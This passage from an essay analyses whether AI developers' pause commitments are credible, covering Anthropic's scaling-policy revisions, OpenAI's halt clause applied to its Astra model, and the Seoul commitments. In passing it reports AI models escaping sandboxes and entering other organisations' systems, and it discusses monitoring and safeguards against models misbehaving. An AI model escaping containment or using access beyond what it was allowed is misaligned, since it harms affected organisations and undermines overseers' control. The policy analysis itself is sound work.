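OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 don't provide that evidence. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connected the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, and the September pause also followed an escape. OpenAI must also have restricted internal use of its frontier models during the September pause, because *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable) quotes it as saying that it resumed "internal inference" of them on the same day as RL. Even so, 11 days of delay would cost only about $210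 million at the rate in the example. A company worried about another escape would probably accept that cost even if it hadn't promised to pause.

An incident may also raise p and R for a while. Journalists and regulators pay more attention, and an organisation whose systems the model entered will want to know how the developer is responding. A developer that secretly resumed training during that time would be more likely to get caught, and people would be angrier if it were.

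These effects fade. B should fall once the developer has repaired the fault, and it is then right to resume training. But B may also fall because managers stop worrying after a few quiet months. An outsider who sees only that training has resumed can't tell which happened.

Anthropic's delayed pretraining run suggests that a developer can pause without a new incident to prompt it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay wasn't due to any incident, or even to "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred", and that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models. However, Claude models had got into other organisations' systems earlier in the year, so Anthropic's leaders already had examples of what could go wrong.

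### Smaller promises

A developer can make a promise easier to keep by promising less. Suppose it promises to halt only its largest training run, and continued research reduces the delay to its next model from 13 weeks to four. The halt costs $540 million, less than the expected loss of $600 million from breaking the promise, so the developer does better by keeping it even if B is zero. But this promise also restrains the developer less, because more than two-thirds of the progress that a full halt would have prevented still happens.

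Anthropic's six-week delay is partial in this way. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If that research recovered two of the six weeks, the delay would cost the developer in the example $540 million instead of $810 million. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and dozens of engineers have already moved there from capabilities work. These moves make the delay more expensive than its length alone would, because those people would otherwise have helped build the next model.

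Schelling suggested dividing large promises into small ones. He imagined two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and each has a reason to continue while the other does.

A developer could similarly announce a four-week halt, publish what it learned, and then decide whether to announce another. Three such halts would cost $1.62 billion, but the developer would never have to keep a promise that cost more than $540 million. The disadvantage is that it could end the pause after the first four weeks without breaking its word. Anthropic has a similar choice, because it has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

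Some promises require so little of a developer that keeping them is hardly evidence of anything. One example is the September endorsements of slower development, which the four biggest developers made within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Tech Trenches similarly criticized an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That may be unfair, because a company could sincerely want a joint slowdown, but the pledge doesn't show what Anthropic would give up on its own.

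Share prices don't settle how much the November delay cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to UA.News, while Tech Trenches put the rise at about 7% that morning. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, and the prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little.

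### When a rival pauses too

Competition accounts for much of the difference in how easy pause promises are to keep. Huamani and Chan observe that the leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition has partly driven their progress. According to a proposal for a joint pause, summarised by Fudan University, a company that stops alone falls behind and achieves much less for safety than a joint pause would.

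Suppose $90 million of the $135 million lost each week is sales that go to whichever company has the newest model, and the other $45 million is new spending that customers would make only if better models existed. A developer that pauses alone loses both. If its main rival also pauses, and would restart as soon as the developer did, pausing costs the developer only the $45 million a week. A 13-week training halt then costs $585 million, and the promise to halt is credible if the chance of detecting a violation is at least 0.29, which is just below the assumed chance of 0.3.

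That calculation assumes that the rival always notices when the developer restarts. If the rival notices only 30% of the time, a developer that cheats will usually win the whole $135 million a week while the rival waits. The expected cost of keeping the promise is then about $1.4 billion, and the developer breaks it. If the rival notices 90% of the time, that cost falls to about $700 million, and the expected loss from cheating is $1.8 billion. Inspections are therefore more useful to two companies that agree to pause than to one that pauses alone, because they raise the expected penalty for cheating and reduce the potential gain.

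The agreement also has to be legal. Competitors that jointly decide to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and according to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This is one reason for developers to prefer a law to a contract. A law could also bind every rival, pay for inspectors and impose fines, which would lower C and raise p and R. Amodei argued in his November essay that only a law could ensure everyone complied.

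Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios story, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. It also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, a legal pause could be easier to enforce than a voluntary one. But a developer that supports a law because it would hurt smaller competitors has not shown that it would accept losses itself.

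### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

The condition assumes that a developer must either keep its promise or break it secretly. But a developer can also announce that it has changed the promise, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in February 2026. Employees may resign and critics may object, but the company has not deceived anyone about what it is doing now, so it probably loses less than if it were caught cheating.

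Suppose openly revising a promise costs the developer $300 million. The developer will then revise any promise that costs more than that to keep, unless pausing has benefits of its own or secretly breaking the promise costs even less. The 13-week release pause, which looked secure, now fails. A developer that wouldn't risk releasing the model in secret can change its policy on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The fact that a release is easy to observe doesn't prevent this, because the developer has already announced the change.

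This is the most serious problem for the argument, since it removes the main advantage of a release pause. The ranking of the four pauses holds only if revising a promise is nearly as difficult for a developer as breaking it. A developer could make revision more difficult by agreeing not to change its policy without six months' notice, or by giving an outside body a veto. Schelling noted that people can often persuade the outsider in such an arrangement to release them. In his example, the seller of the house could pay the person who had accepted the buyer's bet to cancel it. A veto is therefore most useful if the outsider gains nothing by agreeing to the change.

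Vague wording makes a promise even easier to revise. Schelling observed that people who want to abandon a commitment look for an interpretation under which they haven't abandoned it. A developer that promised to wait for "adequate" safeguards may not have to change a word, because it can decide that its existing safeguards are adequate.

### Leaders who want to pause

Some leaders may pause because they think it is right, regardless of the effect on their company's profits. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it does not. OpenAI has also made an expensive choice that no known promise required. Huamani and Chan report that it put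 off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. It may also have had business reasons to wait.

Caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei says many of Anthropic's employees joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies often then become more interested in the practice. If a pause attracts researchers whom rivals would otherwise have hired, the developer benefits in a way that has little to do with the danger of the model.

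Conviction and recruitment both count as part of B, but including them makes the condition harder to test, because anyone can explain a pause or a broken promise after the fact by assuming a large or small B. The explanation is useful only if we have evidence about B besides the pause itself, such as what the leaders did when nobody was watching or how they spent money before an incident. Conviction also belongs to particular people. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect of a government, and a change of chief executive should likewise change how people expect a developer to treat its promises.

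A long pause that no promise required would be better evidence of conviction than a short one. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. At the rate in the example, a four-month pause would cost about $2.3 billion, more than the developer in that example could lose by breaking a promise. But Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve Mythos widely in those months, in which case it gave up much less by waiting.

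## What developers promised and what they did

Between 2023 and 2025, developers wrote most of their promises to pause, when the dangers they had in mind were still distant. In 2026, the conditions they had set for pausing were close to being met. Anthropic rewrote its promise in February, before it had declared that a pause was due. In August, OpenAI had to work out what its promise required for a real model.

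### The Seoul commitments, Google DeepMind and Meta

The broadest promise dates from May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider the risk from a model intolerable. In the extreme case, it agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The promise covers training, scaling and release. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them.

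Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in the same month. Under the framework, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as testing more precisely for the capability. Google could therefore follow the framework without pausing anything.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would not release a model that posed a "high" risk and would stop developing one that posed a "critical" risk. In both cases, it would also restrict internal use to a small group of staff. The bar for "critical" is very high, though, because the model has to make possible a catastrophe that couldn't happen without it. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own no longer qualified.

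### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that it was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As its models became more capable, Anthropic had to reach the next level of safeguards or stop. It wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures.

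Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would manage its finances so that it could afford either to pause training or to delay deploying a trained model for an extended period. A company that delays deployment has already paid to train a model it can't yet sell, so it needs more cash in reserve than one that never started the training run.

Anthropic's policy always had an exception for reckless rivals, which the company later widened. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

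Anthropic also loosened some smaller rules after finding them hard to meet. Its public log of changes, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic's argument that a longer interval would prevent rushed testing is reasonable. A more important change came in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. That same month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons and to protect the models from theft.

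Anthropic therefore met, without needing to pause, the one major safeguard requirement that it treated as having come due, but it had narrowed that requirement. In March 2025, it named the capabilities that would require safeguards at levels above ASL-3. According to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined those safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic moved its more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them alone.

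Anthropic kept a condition about its rivals. Previously it started from a high standard and reserved the right to lower it if others were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do so too, or if it has a clear lead.

Outsiders cannot easily tell when a lead is "clear". Amodei has said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests the condition will seldom apply. But he also believes Anthropic had a lead of several months with Mythos in early 2026, just as the new version came into force.

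Anthropic weakened its promise on training more than its promise on deployment, though the deleted sentence had covered both equally. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still commits to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for deployed models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Those protections include software that blocks dangerous requests and controls on who gets access. It makes no comparable minimum commitment on training, apart from security against theft. When its models become able to speed up AI research dramatically, Anthropic promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it says are not "hard commitments". Even on deployment, Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't maintain the protections it still promises.

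Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and the internal models it thinks add significant risk. Each report assesses the overall danger and explains why the company decided to go ahead. The reports are useful to outsiders, but a company can publish a report concluding that a risk is too high and release the model anyway.

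### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results are not persuasive.

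The second reason was that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards at all. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would undermine their purpose.

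These reasons don't support the change equally well. If nobody can meet a security standard, a company that promised to meet it before going further must either stop or break its promise, and Anthropic decided in advance that it wouldn't stop. The ambiguity of the tests is a better argument for clearer triggers, or for pausing when in doubt, than for removing the pause. The decision depends on the further claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world less safe because less careful developers would take the lead. That may be true, but Anthropic had foreseen it in 2023, as the exception for reckless rivals shows.

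### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, went further than the company and argued that firm commitments were a mistake from the start, because nobody knows enough about future AI to choose them well. A company that binds itself to the wrong safeguard has to spend money and effort on it when they would reduce risk more elsewhere.

Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to slow down or pause, so its staff were under great pressure to find that no model had. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. This is a serious objection to any pause commitment that lets the developer judge whether the threshold has been crossed. But using an outside judge would also solve the problem, without removing the promise.

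Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. He didn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He thought it better to admit this early than to abandon the policy at the last moment. He preferred ambitious but achievable targets, and believed such targets had already pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons.

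### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He didn't think the company should pause merely because it had once said it would, and he was glad it had announced the change to its policy openly instead of waiting until the old rules got in the way of a release.

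In a public exchange in 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees told him in private more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. By his account, some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the models from state-backed hackers.

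After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is consistent with the written policy, which Anthropic always reserved the right to revise. But if a company can move a line whenever it gets close, readers can't use that line to predict when the company will pause.

Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerously risky model, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred dropping the promise and explaining why to either keeping it and actually pausing or keeping it and invoking the exception for rivals.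 They also said Anthropic could easily have made other firm promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

"Revised" describes the written record more accurately than "broken", because Anthropic changed the text in public before it had declared that any model required a pause. But Habryka also seems right that, although the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise. Anthropic benefited while the promise stood, because employees could cite it when critics questioned their work, and anyone who took a job there because of it can't get those years back.

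### How soon the old promise might have come due

One threshold in Anthropic's old policy was a model able to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

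The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress at the average 2018–2024 pace into one year. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just researchers' productivity.

METR estimated in October that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The policy's threshold uses a different baseline, 2018–2024. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period than in 2018–2024, the threshold is easier to reach than METR's comparison suggests. The part of the speed-up from hiring or extra chips wouldn't count towards the threshold, but WPXI reported that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

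Under the old rules, passing this higher threshold would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in the time available without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. So if METR's Ajeya Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, the old promise would have begun to apply about eight months after the company dropped it.

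Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic didn't need a policy for that, and in November it used this freedom to delay a pretraining run for six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost, but the November delay was probably too short and too limited to settle whether he was.

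Amodei made a broader promise in a parenthesis in his November essay. He believes AI can be built safely, but wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would be the largest pause of all, but it depends on Anthropic's leaders changing their minds, which outsiders can't observe. In the same essay he called for a law "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. That is close to the rule Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, except that it would bind everyone, which fits the company's view that such a rule works only if rivals have to follow it too.

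### OpenAI's clause on Critical models

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. A forecast was enough to trigger the limit on development. In one example, OpenAI learned that a model would reach "critical" hacking ability within six months, once its training finished. The company would stop training the model until it had suitable safeguards, and a qualified outside auditor would confirm that they worked, if OpenAI could find one.

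The April 2025 version has a shorter rule. If a model becomes Critical in biology and chemistry, in hacking or in improving AI itself, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The word "specified" weakens this commitment, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard. A separate passage requires additional safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it, but it doesn't mention halting.

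The threshold for AI that improves itself is also very high. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. A doubling of speed, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would be far below this threshold.

Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the lower "High" level in hacking, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The rule doesn't cover small-scale use by staff, and the framework doesn't give a number that separates small-scale from large-scale use.

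OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It has to announce this publicly, show that it isn't meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more careful than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which didn't require Anthropic to be more careful than the other developer.

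### The clause applied to Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that fell short of stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. In a post on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

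OpenAI therefore never had a period in which it both called Astra Critical and admitted that its safeguards were inadequate. If the halt clause applied only after OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, it never required a halt. This reading would make the clause almost useless, since a developer could always wait to confirm the level until its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI didn't rely on this reading and slowed down as soon as it suspected that Astra was Critical.

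If the clause applied from 7 August, it is unclear whether OpenAI halted enough. It did not stop all development of Astra, and eleven days later some training and evaluation was continuing under the new security requirements. That would be consistent with the clause if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI described them in general terms, such as isolating risky programs and cutting them off from the internet. Its framework has an appendix of illustrative controls for the High level, but OpenAI didn't publish a list labelled as the Critical standard, so an outsider can't tell on which day the halt was supposed to end.

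The two-week pause in reinforcement learning may have had little to do with the clause, since it followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and could have begun before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. The longer hold on the largest run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, fits the clause better. OpenAI lifted that hold four days before confirming the Critical level.

Altman presented the slowdown as keeping OpenAI's word, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outstripping safety, Axios reported. OpenAI seems to have partly kept its word. It named a trigger in 2025, acted when it suspected the trigger had been reached, accepted some delay, and added safeguards before release. But the framework's plainest words were "halt further development", and some development continued under a standard that only OpenAI could see.

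Two other facts weaken the case a little. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was still working on the rewrite, because models were getting close to that level. The definition it applied to Astra on 1 September was almost word for word the one from 2025. As recently as May, in a document explaining how it complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

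The Financial Times reported that in July, weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses those risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, the company reorganised the staff responsible for spotting the trigger just as the trigger was approaching.

The rewrite will show how much OpenAI wants to bind itself. In August it intended the new version to combine its safeguards for training and deployment, and planned to involve outside organisations. If OpenAI keeps the halt clause, publishes a standard for it and names who will judge whether it applies, the promise will be stronger than the one tested on Astra. In November OpenAI described its pauses as a way of pacing development, but didn't name a condition under which it would have to pause again.

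### Promises and outcomes

| Promise | Kind of pause | Was the trigger reached? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no ASL-3 model without ASL-3 safeguards | Scaling and release | Treated as reached in May 2025 | Kept without a pause, after narrowing the security standard |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023 to February 2026) | Scaling and release | Never declared | Revised |
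| Anthropic: stronger safeguards if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead (since February 2026) | None stated outright | Disputable, since "clear" has no definition | Not openly tested |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Internal use | Unclear | Too new to judge |
| OpenAI: no release of a High model without sufficient safeguards | Release | Yes, for hacking from February 2026 | Kept, in OpenAI's own judgement |
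| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard | Training | Suspected on 7 August 2026, confirmed on 1 September | Partly kept, with a rewrite announced |
| OpenAI: no release of a Critical model without sufficient safeguards | Release | Yes, for Astra | Kept after some delay, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI: pause an activity if staff can't dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes | Training | Apparently, on 20 September 2026 | Apparently kept, since OpenAI halted the run |
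| Google DeepMind: hold development or deployment, or take other steps | Training and release | Unclear | Hard to break, because of the alternative |
| Meta: no release at "high" risk, no further development at "critical" | Training, release and some internal use | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seoul signatories: neither develop nor deploy if the risk is intolerable | Training, scaling and release | Each company decides | Not openly tested |

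Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly broke any of the promises in the table. This is weaker evidence that their promises are credible than it looks, because in almost every case the company that made the promise also decided whether the trigger had been reached and whether its response was sufficient.

The public record would also omit promises that a company quietly ignored. If developers reached ten triggers for a pause, publicly paused for four and ignored the other six without saying so, outsiders would count four promises kept and none broken. Outsiders know about Anthropic's revision only because the company announced it, and a company that judged every borderline model to be below the threshold would have a cleaner record.

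There are also very few cases. A developer that kept only half its promises would still have a one in eight chance of keeping three in a row. The OpenAI cases aren't all independent, since two of the four concern the same model in the same few weeks.

Most of the pauses that happened followed an incident, including OpenAI's two training pauses, its pause in staff use of the long-horizon model, and Anthropic's freeze on some training environments. The developer had named the condition in advance in only two cases. OpenAI's framework covered the slowdown of Astra, which also came within weeks of a break-in. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, published in August, apparently covered the run it halted on 20 September, but didn't require the wider pause that followed. Anthropic's delay to pretraining didn't follow a new incident, and no promise required it.
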